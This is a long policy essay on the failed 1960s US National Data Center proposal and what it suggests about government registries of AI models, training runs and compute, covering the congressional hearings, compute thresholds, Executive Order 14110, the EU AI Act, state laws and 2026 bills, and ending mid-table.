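# The Defeated National Data Center and Its Lessons for Registries of AI Models and Compute

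## The National Data Center proposal and how it was stopped, 1965 to 1970

The National Data Center was a plan to bring the US government's computerised statistical records together for research. Social scientists proposed it in 1965, and the Bureau of the Budget (the White House office that oversaw federal spending) took it up. Members of Congress and the press attacked it as a threat to liberty, often calling it the National Data Bank. Congress never voted on the plan because nobody introduced a bill. Officials put it off under pressure in 1967 and again in 1968. *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013) shows from the Bureau's archives that the Bureau's successor had stopped working on the plan by 1970.

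The episode matters again because of proposals for government registries of advanced AI, which would record the most capable models, the large computing runs that train them, or who holds the chips. Like the center, such a registry would gather scattered information for a purpose its planners consider plainly useful. The objections resemble those of 1966: it would concentrate power, outsiders could break into it, and officials would find new uses for it. How well those objections apply to AI registries depends partly on what the center's planners intended and on why they lost.

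### Records that nobody could join

By the late 1950s, American economists were complaining that they could not get access to the government data they needed. The American Economic Association passed the problem to the Social Science Research Council, which set up a committee under Richard Ruggles, an economist at Yale. The committee spent three years visiting agencies. According to Kraus's summary, it counted 20 statistical agencies with over 600 major data sets, stored on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers often could not find out what data existed, let alone borrow it.

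Yorsz (1976), in *A Study of the Movement for A National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)*, a master's thesis based on interviews with eight participants, reported that agencies usually ran surveys to produce particular tables. Once the tables were published, staff often destroyed the raw data or kept tapes full of errors that they had corrected only in the published figures. Classification schemes also differed between agencies. The statistical system was becoming more decentralized as well, with the three largest statistical agencies' share of federal spending on major statistical programs falling from 92% in 1934 to 60% by 1966.

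Magnetic tape made this look wasteful. One reel held as much as 100,000 punch cards, so it became practical for agencies to keep raw data and copy it for others. Computers also changed how officials could estimate the revenue from a change in tax law. They had always worked from aggregate tables, but with a program and a sample of 100,000 returns, they could recompute every return under the proposed rule and see who gained and who lost.

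The planners wanted records about individuals because some statistics require matching records held by different agencies. Yorsz gives the example of an economist who wants to know what multiple of its yearly income a family spends on a home, at each level of income. One agency has a tape of names, addresses and incomes for a city, and another has a tape of names, addresses and house values. The economist has no interest in any particular family, and the published result would name none. But somebody has to match the two tapes household by household before taking averages, so the tapes must keep the names or some substitute for them. Confidentiality rules often stopped agencies from giving each other such tapes. A center with authority over both tapes could match them itself and release only the averages.

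### Three reports

Ruggles's committee reported in April 1965. It wanted a center with the authority to obtain a copy of any computer tape that a federal agency produced, with its own computers and staff who knew the data. The committee compared this center to the Library of Congress. Scholars would pay for tabulations and receive aggregates. The description took up less than two of the report's fifteen pages, by Yorsz's count, and the committee did not specify which data the center would hold or where in the government it would sit. The committee noted that agencies had collected much of the material under a pledge of confidentiality, and said that releasing aggregates, or records without the geographic detail, would keep the pledge. This addressed what outsiders might learn from the center, but the committee gave virtually no attention to privacy in any wider sense.

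The Bureau of the Budget then paid Edgar Dunn, a former Commerce Department official at the research organisation Resources for the Future, less than $12,000 to review the idea. In a December 1965 report, Dunn endorsed a center but changed its purpose. Dunn saw incompatible files as the obstacle and argued that storing them in one building would achieve little if each agency still classified firms and households in its own way. Once all agencies followed common standards, a center could borrow the tapes it needed, run the analysis and return them. Dunn proposed the name National Data Service Center to reflect this purpose.

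Dunn then undercut this by recommending that the government quickly gather about 9,000 tapes as the nucleus of an archive, for roughly $260,000. He said the Bureau could probably do so without asking Congress first. The full archive might reach 20,000 reels. *The Federal Data Center* (Chartrand, 1968), a Library of Congress briefing, listed the nucleus's main holdings: 5,300 reels from the Internal Revenue Service, 1,900 of social security data, 750 of census housing data and 375 of current population data. About four fifths of the nucleus would therefore have come from the tax and social security authorities, which keep files on named people in order to run programs. Dunn later explained that the aim had been to save clean tapes from destruction until someone could judge their value, and admitted that his report had not made this clear. Readers took the 9,000 tapes, close to a third of all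 those Ruggles's committee had counted, as the first instalment of something much larger.

Dunn discussed disclosure only briefly. He noted that the rules on releasing information were becoming more restrictive, and he proposed a sensible technique called "disclosure by-passing", in which the center would process sensitive records itself and release only results that identified nobody. In an appendix, staff of the National Bureau of Standards promised confidentiality audits before any release and conceded that these audits raised hard questions.

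Ruggles still wanted the files in one place. According to Yorsz, Ruggles persuaded Charles Schultze, the Bureau's director, to appoint another task force, led by Carl Kaysen, an economist Ruggles knew to be sympathetic. Ruggles was a member and the main author of its report, which appeared in October 1966 and went furthest of the three. The task force wanted all the government's large-scale demographic, economic and social data in a single facility. Its staff would integrate the data as far as they could while preserving as much of the original content as possible. A new Director of the Federal Statistical System, in the President's executive office, would oversee both the center and the Census Bureau.

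Kaysen's group did say unanimously that no one should be able to use the data in a way that violated an individual's right to privacy. It gave the details in a two-page annex, which it added only after Congress had held hearings. In the annex, the group left the problem to Congress, which could set a legal standard for disclosure and separate socioeconomic data from the personal histories in personnel and police files. Kraus found a note in which Kaysen warned a Bureau official that the annex might need toning down, because he "kind of got mad at Gallagher".

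### The hearings

Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat, chaired the House Special Subcommittee on Invasion of Privacy. He took up the data center after an inquiry into personality tests for federal employees, while other committees were investigating lie detectors, wiretaps and background checks. *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022) counts four sets of hearings on computers and government data held by House and Senate committees in 1966 and 1967. Dunn testified first, in June 1966, before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edward Long of Missouri, whose main interest was electronic eavesdropping. Dunn was the only witness on the subject.

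Eight witnesses testified at the House hearings of 26 to 28 July 1966, which dealt only with computers and privacy. On the first day the subcommittee heard Vance Packard, a popular writer on privacy and consumer society, and Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale. Ruggles and Dunn testified on the second day, along with Raymond Bowman, who ran the Bureau's Office of Statistical Standards. On the third day two computer specialists, Burton Squires of the University of Illinois and Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation, discussed how intruders might get into such a system. The same day, Robert Gallati described the identification and intelligence system he directed for New York State.

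The inquiry was hardly neutral. Yorsz points out that nobody asked a witness from outside the executive branch what good the center might do, and that all three members of the subcommittee disliked the idea before they began. Gallagher said in his opening remarks that such records struck at the Judeo-Christian idea of "forgive and forget", since a computer does neither. But he did not oppose statistics as such. He also said he wanted guidelines that would protect confidentiality and let researchers continue their work, and he did not support Jackson Betts, an Ohio Republican, when Betts tried in 1967 to make most census questions voluntary.

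Packard listed the records an ordinary life leaves: birth certificates, tax returns, school grades, hospital files, even removal firms' inventories of people's furniture. Few people minded these records while they were kept in different offices, but putting them in one place would create a dossier, a file that joins records about one named person from several sources. Reich drew on his experience of writing references for students. An employer who receives a bad reference can question it, and the candidate may get a chance to answer. In a central file, the same judgement would still be there ten years later, and people would use it because it was available. The hearings also raised the example of a driver with a few speeding tickets, whom a condensed central record might show as having a criminal history, which would be accurate in a sense but misleading.

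The proponents' answers hurt their case. Gallagher asked why neither Ruggles nor Dunn had discussed privacy, and Bowman replied that everyone in the field had taken it for granted: "it didn't get mentioned. I am very sorry." Bowman seemed unfamiliar with Dunn's list of 9,000 tapes and gave no examples of files that the center would accept or refuse. He correctly insisted that no proposal was ready for Congress to judge yet, but this did not help.

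Dunn distinguished statistical systems, which produce facts about groups, from intelligence systems, which produce facts about named individuals. This distinction should have helped the proposal's supporters more than it did, but it depended on what a system produced, and the congressmen were concerned with what would go into it. Ruggles spent much of his testimony explaining that identifying names or numbers had to stay on the tapes, since otherwise nobody could match one agency's file to another's. The members eventually accepted this, but it made matters worse, because several of them thought that a file with names in it was already an intelligence file.

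The critics were largely right technically. A machine that can match a person's tax and census records to compute an average can also print the matched records. Keeping the center statistical would have depended on a rule about what its staff could release and on the habits of the people who applied it, but the proponents offered no such rule. They pointed to the Census Bureau, which had a strict confidentiality law and an excellent record of obeying it. Congress was also thinking of the tax authorities, whose record Yorsz calls abysmal.

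Gallagher told the House in August 1966 that he accepted the Bureau's word that it did not intend to build dossiers. His concern was "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". In April 1967, in a speech to computer professionals in Atlantic City that Kraus summarises, he named five threats:

1. errors in the data;
2. distortion of the information through technical malfunction;
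3. misuse by people who work with the data;
4. misuse by people who reach it from a distance;
5. violations of the confidentiality rules.

All five threats on this list are mistakes, faults or breaches. The list leaves out the risk of a lawful decision to put the records to a new use, which Gallagher's speech the previous August was almost entirely about. That risk needs a different remedy, because better engineering and stricter supervision can reduce the five listed threats but would not stop a later Congress from changing the center's purpose.

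Long's subcommittee had meanwhile asked federal agencies what records they already held on individuals. The total came to more than three billion, including criminal histories, mental health records and financial details. The subcommittee concluded that much of this information was irrelevant and that some of the confidentiality rules meant little or went unenforced. The finding made the fear of dossiers more credible, because the records needed to compile them already existed and some agencies were careless with them. It also meant that stopping the center would leave all of those records in the agencies' files.

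The press almost unanimously opposed the center. *The New York Times* wrote of an "Orwellian nightmare", and *The Wall Street Journal*, which had run the one favourable article that Yorsz found, urged Congress to kill the Bureau's "incipient octopus". *Time*'s report on the hearings called the center, as Gallagher saw it, a "computerized fact vampire". A Winston-Salem newspaper told readers that the computer would eventually hold every citizen's life history, including school grades and personality traits. The Daughters of the American Revolution passed a resolution against the center, and private citizens wrote to the President. A few people considered the question more carefully. Canon Michael Hamilton, preaching at Washington Cathedral in September 1966, granted that evil men who gained control of the center could dismantle any safeguard, but concluded that the country should cautiously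 go ahead.

### The case for the center

After the Senate hearing, Dunn wrote to colleagues that he did not have "the foggiest idea" what had set off the row. By early 1967 he was calling his near silence on privacy "a gigantic oversight". He explained that he had been writing for federal statisticians, who all assumed that respondents would be protected because no statistical agency could keep people's cooperation otherwise. The explanation is believable, but it also supports Gallagher's point that the planners had talked only to each other.

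Kaysen made the most direct argument for the data center in *The Public Interest* in 1967. He did not deny that it could go wrong, but he wrote that the dangers were unlikely enough to be outweighed by a better understanding of the economy and society, and by the better policy that would follow. His argument depends on the probability of harm and the value of the benefits, neither of which anybody had measured, and on whether the harm could be undone. Several critics thought that a government with a finished dossier system would never give it up, which gave them reason to refuse even a small chance of one.

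The defenders had some evidence that the risk was small. Herman Miller, who headed the Census Bureau's population division, pointed out in 1968 that there had not been a single scandal over misuse of census records. Dunn told the Joint Economic Committee of Congress in 1967 that people overrated the temptation to use a statistical system for intelligence purposes. The census record is good evidence about the Census Bureau, but weaker evidence about a new body that would hold tax and social security files as well. Yorsz faults the statisticians for never asking how their traditions might change inside a centralised structure. Ruggles argued instead that central custody can improve privacy where scattered keepers have abused their files, and the Senate survey gave this argument some support.

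The Joint Economic Committee was the only body in Congress that sided with the planners. Its August 1967 report, which Chartrand summarises, called current statistical information "totally inadequate" for the policy needs of the time and recommended that the government integrate its statistical programs and set up a national statistical center. Later experience suggests that the promised savings were at least partly real. Even without a data center, the Census Bureau took data on small businesses for its 1982 economic and agricultural censuses from records that other agencies already held. According to Kraus, this eliminated four million questionnaires and saved nearly $70 million.

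### The retreat

Kraus shows from the Bureau's files that work on a smaller version of the center continued for well over a year after the autumn of 1966, when Yorsz says the plan effectively died. In February 1967 Schultze met Gallagher and agreed that the center, if approved, would hold only statistical summaries and sample data. In March Gallagher announced that Schultze had promised to take no further action before a full study of the consequences. Bowman told the Joint Economic Committee that spring that the center would hold no "universe data", meaning records that covered an entire population. In August Charles Zwick, then the Bureau's assistant director, assured the American Bar Association that the center would not collect data itself, would not cover all individuals or firms, and would hold nothing from investigators' files.

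These concessions weakened the plan considerably. Sampling protects privacy well because most people are not in the file. But it hinders record linkage, the joining of entries about the same person from different databases, and linkage was the plan's main purpose. If two agencies each draw an independent 1% sample, only about one person in ten thousand appears in both. The planners could have had every agency sample the same people, but they would then have had to identify those people across files, which would have meant bringing back the names.

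The concessions did not satisfy everyone. Betts told the House in August 1967 that legal safeguards would not, in the end, stop an overzealous bureaucrat or an autocratic government from using a data center against its detractors. No promise about sampling could resolve this objection, since whoever ran the center later could withdraw it.

Late in 1967 Bowman began to draft a Federal Statistical Service Center Act, which would have put the center in the Department of Commerce and given outside researchers access to data stripped of identifying information. He agreed that the bill should contain privacy safeguards but admitted that he was unsure how to write them. No member of Congress introduced the bill. In the spring of 1968 Zwick, by then the Bureau's director, told Gallagher that his staff would work out a specific plan and show it to the interested parties before considering it a proposal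 for Congress. Zwick doubted that this would happen soon, given other priorities, and Gallagher said he was delighted.

In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the center until experts had fully explored the technical requirements for protecting privacy. It also recommended that any center the government built should keep data only in aggregate form, so that nobody could identify an individual, and should be run by an independent commission rather than an existing agency. Taken literally, the rule about aggregates would have ended record linkage, because nobody can match averages household by household. The Nixon administration, which took office in January 1969, opposed centralised government on principle. Bowman retired that year, and in 1970 the President reorganised the Bureau into the Office of Management and Budget, whose staff did not pursue the proposal.

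### Why the plan failed

*Americans on File*, published in the Christchurch *Press* in May 1968, named Gallagher as the biggest reason for the stalemate. He was certainly the most immediate reason, but it is harder to say how much his arguments achieved by themselves.

Kraus puts much of the blame on communication. The original proposals gave few details about what the center would and would not hold, and the public guessed at the rest. Yorsz agrees that the proponents mishandled the hearings, and adds that the idea reached Congress perhaps a year before it was ready. But he doubts that a better presentation would have saved it. He thinks many people disliked centralisation in itself, however good the security, because the inconvenience of scattered files had protected them and the center would have removed that protection.

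The evidence for this verdict has limits. Yorsz infers public feeling from newspapers, and his eight interviewees came from universities and the executive branch, not Congress. People who have lost an argument may also prefer to believe that nobody could have won it. But FEDNET, a computer network that another federal agency planned in the early 1970s, met similar hostility, which suggests that the problem went deeper than Ruggles's and Dunn's drafting.

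General distrust of government also helped to stop the proposal. In 1967 and 1968 members of Congress introduced 44 bills to limit what the census could compel people to answer, and in the next two years they introduced another 70. None passed, but they showed that the distrust extended even to the agency with the cleanest record in the federal government. The same distrust later helped to pass the Privacy Act of 1974. Yorsz also blames the Vietnam War, which by late 1967 had left the bureaucracy demoralised and reluctant to fight over data.

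Objections from inside the statistical system deserve more notice than they get. Morris Hansen, the Census Bureau's chief statistician, thought that massive centralisation was unnecessary and that its advocates had no idea how hard it was to match records. Suppose two files each contain two people named John Smith. Anyone matching the files must either discard all four records or guess which belong together. Addresses help until somebody moves, and the same man may be Jim on one form and Jimmy on another. In January 1967 the Census Bureau told an advisory committee of economists that, with the records and computers then available, most government files could not be matched and the rest would be very expensive to match. Ruggles attributed Hansen's opposition to rivalry, since a large center outside the Census Bureau would have lowered the Bureau's standing. He may have been right about the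 motive, but the records were hard to match regardless.

Other professionals shared the doubts. The director of the National Center for Health Statistics called the data bank's proponents "wildly optimistic" about what data was available. The American Statistical Association supported a center in principle but told the Bureau that Kaysen's group was going "too far, too fast". These objections got little newspaper coverage, but they left the plan with few allies. The one statistical agency that had taken an interest opposed it, Bowman had never cared for it, and Schultze was busy with other things. The privacy objection would probably have forced large changes to any version of the center, but it could stop this one entirely because hardly anyone in the government was willing to fight for it.

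Contrary to the familiar picture, none of the three reports proposed a file on every citizen, or asked for the police and school records that Gallagher feared would follow. Ruggles's committee had confined its study to economic data, and Dunn wanted most tapes to stay where they were. *When the State Chooses Not to See* (Bassney and Clemens, 2023) treats the center as a lost chance at "a centralized, integrated, national system of data collection", but Bowman had advised Kaysen's group at the outset that the center should collect nothing directly from the public. The critics were wrong about what the planners intended, but they had better grounds to worry about what the plans allowed. Kaysen's group asked for all the large-scale data in as much of its original detail as possible, and tax and social security tapes made up most of the archive that Dunn wanted to gather first. The promise to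 hold only summaries and samples came in February 1967, seven months after the House hearings.

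## What registries of AI models, training runs and compute record

The planners of the National Data Center never settled which files it would take, and their critics suggested it would include police records and school grades. Most proposals for AI registries list their fields, so a reader can check what the registries would hold. But people use the word "registry" for several different kinds of record, and some laws that sound as if they create a registry do not.

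A model registry is a government record of AI models that lists who is responsible for each one and reported facts such as its size or safety test results. A training-run registry covers the large computing jobs that produce models, whether planned, under way or finished. A compute registry lists who holds large stocks of AI chips, how many they hold and where. Suppose a company fills a building with chips in January, starts training a model there in March and releases it in September. The company would appear in the compute registry in January and the training-run registry in March or earlier, but it might not appear in the model registry until just before the release.

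Licensing differs from registration because nobody may begin a licensed activity without permission, which the authority can refuse. A registrar only receives what the law requires people to report. Under a public disclosure rule, a developer posts information on its own website, and the government need not keep a file. Incident reporting creates a government file only after something has gone wrong, so a developer without accidents may never appear in it.

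Under the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a bill in Congress from the Office of Rep. Moran, a department secretary would set thresholds and then designate the models and developers that must report incidents. The list of designated models would be a small model registry, even though the bill is about incident reporting.

Edgar Dunn defended the National Data Center by saying it would be a statistical system, not an intelligence system. AI registries can't use that defence, because a registry is meant to show officials which company trained which model. That makes it an intelligence system, though its subjects are mainly companies and machines. Because this purpose is open, a registry avoids the suspicion of a hidden purpose that did the center so much harm. But the need to identify companies also rules out the simplest safeguard the center's planners had, releasing only averages.

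### Training compute, and how chips can check it

Most of the proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models to cover. For the main stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, engineers estimate it with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

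Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 5 × 10^13 tokens of text takes 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^26, operations. That is three times the threshold of 10^26 that most American laws and bills use.

The same number shows how many chips the developer needs. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second is roughly as fast as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that came out in 2022. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of the rated speed is a reasonable assumption for a large run. With 100,000 such chips:

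100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

3 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days

This is why records of chips can check records of training runs. If a developer reports a run of this size but a compute registry shows that it has only 10,000 chips, the run should have taken almost two and a half years, so either the developer rented more chips or one of the records is wrong. Over a full year, 100,000 chips can supply about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, enough for four such runs. If their owner reports only one, an inspector has good reason to ask what the chips were doing for the other nine months. The answer may well be innocent, because companies also use chips to serve customers and run small experiments, and some chips stand idle. A chip record therefore gives only an upper limit on what a company trained.

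The formula has weaknesses that matter when a law uses it to set a threshold. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N is the number in use. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters at a time, training it on the same text would take 3 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold. The two models would look the same in a registry that recorded parameters but not compute. The formula also omits later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives scores. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, adds the compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes to the total.

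### The case for registering models

The best-known proposal for a model registry is *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Tim O'Reilly, who runs a technology publisher. They noted that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose, and that even the companies could only guess at what their competitors had. They argued that decisions with such large consequences should not rest on information that only the companies could see, though they did not accuse the companies of carelessness.

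In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) worked out the idea in much more detail. Hadfield was one of the four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the paper, so the two works are one proposal at two stages. McKernon and colleagues gave registries four purposes: to let governments monitor what the most capable models can do, to help them enforce rules by showing which models a rule covers and who is responsible for them, to support new regulation, and to build expertise inside government.

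The 2023 proposal asked developers to describe four things in confidence: the model's size, its training methods, its training data and its known capabilities. The model itself and the training files would stay with the developer. The 2024 version has a longer list:

- basic information about the developer, and whether the model is open-source;
- the number of parameters and the compute used, including compute used after the main training run;
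- the amount, type and source of the training data;
- a general description of the model's design and of the hardware;
- the security measures that protect its key components;
- the results of the developer's own tests;
- what the model does, and how the developer monitors it after release.

McKernon and colleagues also wanted the registry to collect only the information its purposes require. Developers would mostly report what they already know. Their proposal is far more disciplined than the one Carl Kaysen's task force made in 1966. But one of the registry's stated purposes is to support regulation that hasn't been written yet, and almost any data field might turn out to be useful for that.

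Both versions defined the threshold by the best models of the day. Hadfield and colleagues put it slightly above GPT-4, the OpenAI model that had just appeared. A year later, the second version proposed setting it above every model already on the market but low enough to catch the next generation. A threshold set this way soon goes out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which the 100,000 chips in the example could perform in six days. By mid-2025 Epoch had counted more than thirty models above 10^25. A registry meant for a handful of models would soon hold dozens unless somebody kept raising the threshold, and that person would decide who had to file.

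Developers would register a model before releasing it and check the entry twice a year. They could group related models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable ones. Tying registration to release keeps the burden low, but a company that trained a model and used it only for its own research would not have to register it, however capable it was. The bills now before Congress treat internal use as a danger in its own right, so this gap looks more serious than it did in 2024.

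The most distinctive part of the proposal is that it would use customers to make developers comply. Hadfield and colleagues wanted governments to make it illegal to use an unregistered model, not just to offer one, so that customers would ask for proof of registration before buying. McKernon and colleagues kept this rule and added fines set as a percentage of the developer's annual turnover. Enforcement through customers has an advantage over fines because a foreign developer with no local office can ignore a fine more easily than the loss of a market. It would not affect a developer that has no customers, and the rule would be hard to enforce against people who download a free model and run it at home.

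The customer rule also brings the registry closer to licensing, which McKernon and colleagues ruled out. The 2023 proposal made removal from the registry the minimum penalty for an inadequate or deceptive filing. If using an unregistered model is illegal, an official who finds a filing inadequate can take the model off the market. The developer would not need permission to start, but would need the registrar's continued acceptance to carry on. How much this matters depends on who judges a filing and whether the developer can appeal, neither of which the 2023 proposal discussed.

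Hadfield and colleagues also argued that most companies that register will be harmless, and that those avoiding registration will draw attention to themselves. A registry lists only the companies that filed, so this argument depends on some other evidence to reveal the ones that did not. Chip records are the obvious candidate, because a large training run needs a great many chips, whatever the developer chooses to report.

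Both works cite precedents, and McKernon and colleagues describe them in detail. The US Food and Drug Administration registers food plants, drug makers and medical devices. European chemical companies must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must report what they hold and who has access to it. These examples show that registration is common, but they are weaker evidence that it works by itself, because each registry supports a regulator with other powers. Inspectors visit the pathogen laboratories, and the government checks the backgrounds of key staff. European chemical companies need special authorisation for the most worrying substances. Many of the products the FDA oversees need approval before sale. McKernon and colleagues propose a registry without licences or mandatory safety standards.

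Company registration is a closer match. A company that registers must name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf, so that anyone it harms knows whom to sue. A model registry could do at least this much with very few fields.

Hadfield and colleagues suggested that existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might let the US government start a registry without new legislation. In 1965, Dunn made much the same argument about his 9,000 tapes. He may have been legally correct, but that did not help him when Congress found out.

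### Registering developers instead

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies rather than models. They wrote that training compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, and that many risks depend on how a company behaves, such as how well it guards its models or how it uses them internally. They suggested covering companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year. A list of such companies would be short and change slowly, and a company can hardly hide spending on that scale from its investors or suppliers.

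The FRONTIER Act classifies AI developers by both training compute and finances. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It is "large" if over the past three years it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said in a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that tying coverage to investment would let smaller innovators avoid rules written for the largest companies.

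The revenue test creates an odd exemption. A company must pass both tests to count as large, so one that spent $20 billion on training but sold almost nothing would escape the large tier's duties, including registration. This might well happen if a company kept its best models for its own use. Such a company would still have to report serious incidents.

The bill also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, which protects small companies from a regulator who wants to expand its reach. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and the bill tells officials to consider such advances when they review the thresholds. If dangerous models came to require little compute to train, only Congress could lower the thresholds to cover them.

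### What the United States required in 2023 and 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closer to creating training-run and compute registries than anything else in US federal policy. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies developing or planning to develop a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report their current and planned training to the federal government. They also had to report who held the finished model, how they protected it and how it had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

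Anyone who acquired or held a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second in one data center had to report its location and total computing power. That threshold equals 100,000 of the chips in the worked example. A cluster of 50,000 of these chips fell well below it, yet could complete in 58 days a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting training runs. The developer would have had to report the run, but the government would have had no record of the chips to check the report against.

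The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey and in September 2024 proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Every quarter, companies would have had to report any training runs or clusters above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and then answer the department's questions. The Defense Production Act keeps such information confidential by default, so the public would not have seen it. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

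### Europe's two records

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers plan their computing in advance, so they can often tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

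The EU's AI Act creates a limited model registry. The public gets a list of models, while developers keep the detailed technical documents, including figures for training compute and energy use, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. An earlier draft of the Act would have put details of these models in a public database. In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues contrasted that plan with their own proposal for a confidential registry. The final Act is closer to their proposal than the earlier draft was.

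The Act also provides for a database of AI systems with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring students. Developers must register each system before putting it on the market, and most entries will be public, apart from those for policing, migration and border control. Registration depends on a system's use rather than its capability, so a simple program that ranks CVs would have to be registered, but a frontier model would not if its developer offered it for none of the listed uses. A 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

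### The American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends this approach by arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and creates no registry. Developers publish a report on their own websites when they release a new frontier model, and large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, also publish a safety framework. Developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in danger. Every three months, large developers also send the office a summary of the risks from using their models internally, so the office will still learn who they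 are. The public cannot obtain the incident reports or the summaries through the state's public-records law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates a registry, but only of developers. Large developers must identify themselves and their owners in a statement filed with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must also report safety incidents within 72 hours.

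### Bills in Congress

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record of the FRONTIER Act's progress, lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions a "public registry of filed developers", and this is accurate, because the registration clause covers nothing else. A large developer would file a statement each year with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, giving:

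- its names and addresses;
- everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or has done so in the past five years, if it is privately held;
- everyone who owns at least half of it, if it is publicly traded;
- three people whom officials can contact.

A developer would have to file again whenever it transferred ownership of a frontier model, and pay a fee to cover the system's cost. The Under Secretary would publish the list of developers without their contact details. Failing to file would cost a developer $10,000 a day.

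The statement has no field for models, training runs or chips, but it names people. Many early employees and investors own shares in private AI companies, and anyone who had held 5% of one in the past five years would be in the file, even after selling. Only these entries in the registry resemble what worried Congress in 1966, and they concern a small and mostly wealthy group.

The bill forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement. The clause gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a complete and truthful statement, so the requirement differs from a licence. Stopping a model would require a separate order from the Secretary of Commerce. According to Trahan's office, the Secretary would have to find in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, or make a preliminary finding for a provisional order of up to 45 days.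 The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing.

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish a machine-readable report on each new frontier model, with its release date, intended uses and risk assessments. They could redact trade secrets and security details, but would then have to send the Under Secretary the full version. Anyone could build a public model registry by collecting the published reports. The government would automatically receive only the full versions of redacted reports, so its own collection would be incomplete but unusually sensitive.

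Developers would report serious incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. Large developers would also send a summary of the risks from internal use about every three months. Only staff with a specific need could read these reports, but any of the fifty state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies.

Trahan has since revised the bill without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the new version with two rival bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July text of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own reporting and audit requirements.

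Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, a licensing bill, on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The licensing authority would have a record of every model submitted for approval, so the bill would create something like a model registry as a by-product.

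The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, relies on government testing by evaluators who would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a company's models improve or how many resources go into developing them. Officials could hardly enforce a limit on resources without knowing how much compute each training run used, so this power would probably require records of training runs, even if nobody called them a registry. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

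Two other bills would create registers for narrower purposes. As the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) described it in February, the CLEAR Act would make developers notify the Register of Copyrights before releasing a new generative model and summarise the copyrighted works used to build it. These records would be organised by model, but they would be meant to protect authors and musicians, not to prevent disasters. A bill published by the Office of Sen. Blackburn has a subtitle on registering foreign AI developers, which includes a public registry.

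The accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors examine and report on a company, but hiring them does not give the government a record of its models, training runs or chips.

| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Who files what, and when | Who receives and reads it | What it creates |
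|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Developers: current and planned runs above 10^26 operations. Cluster holders: location and power | Federal government, in confidence | Registry of training runs and compute |
| Commerce Department rule, 2024 | Proposed, never final | The same, every quarter | Commerce Department, in confidence | Registry of training runs and compute |
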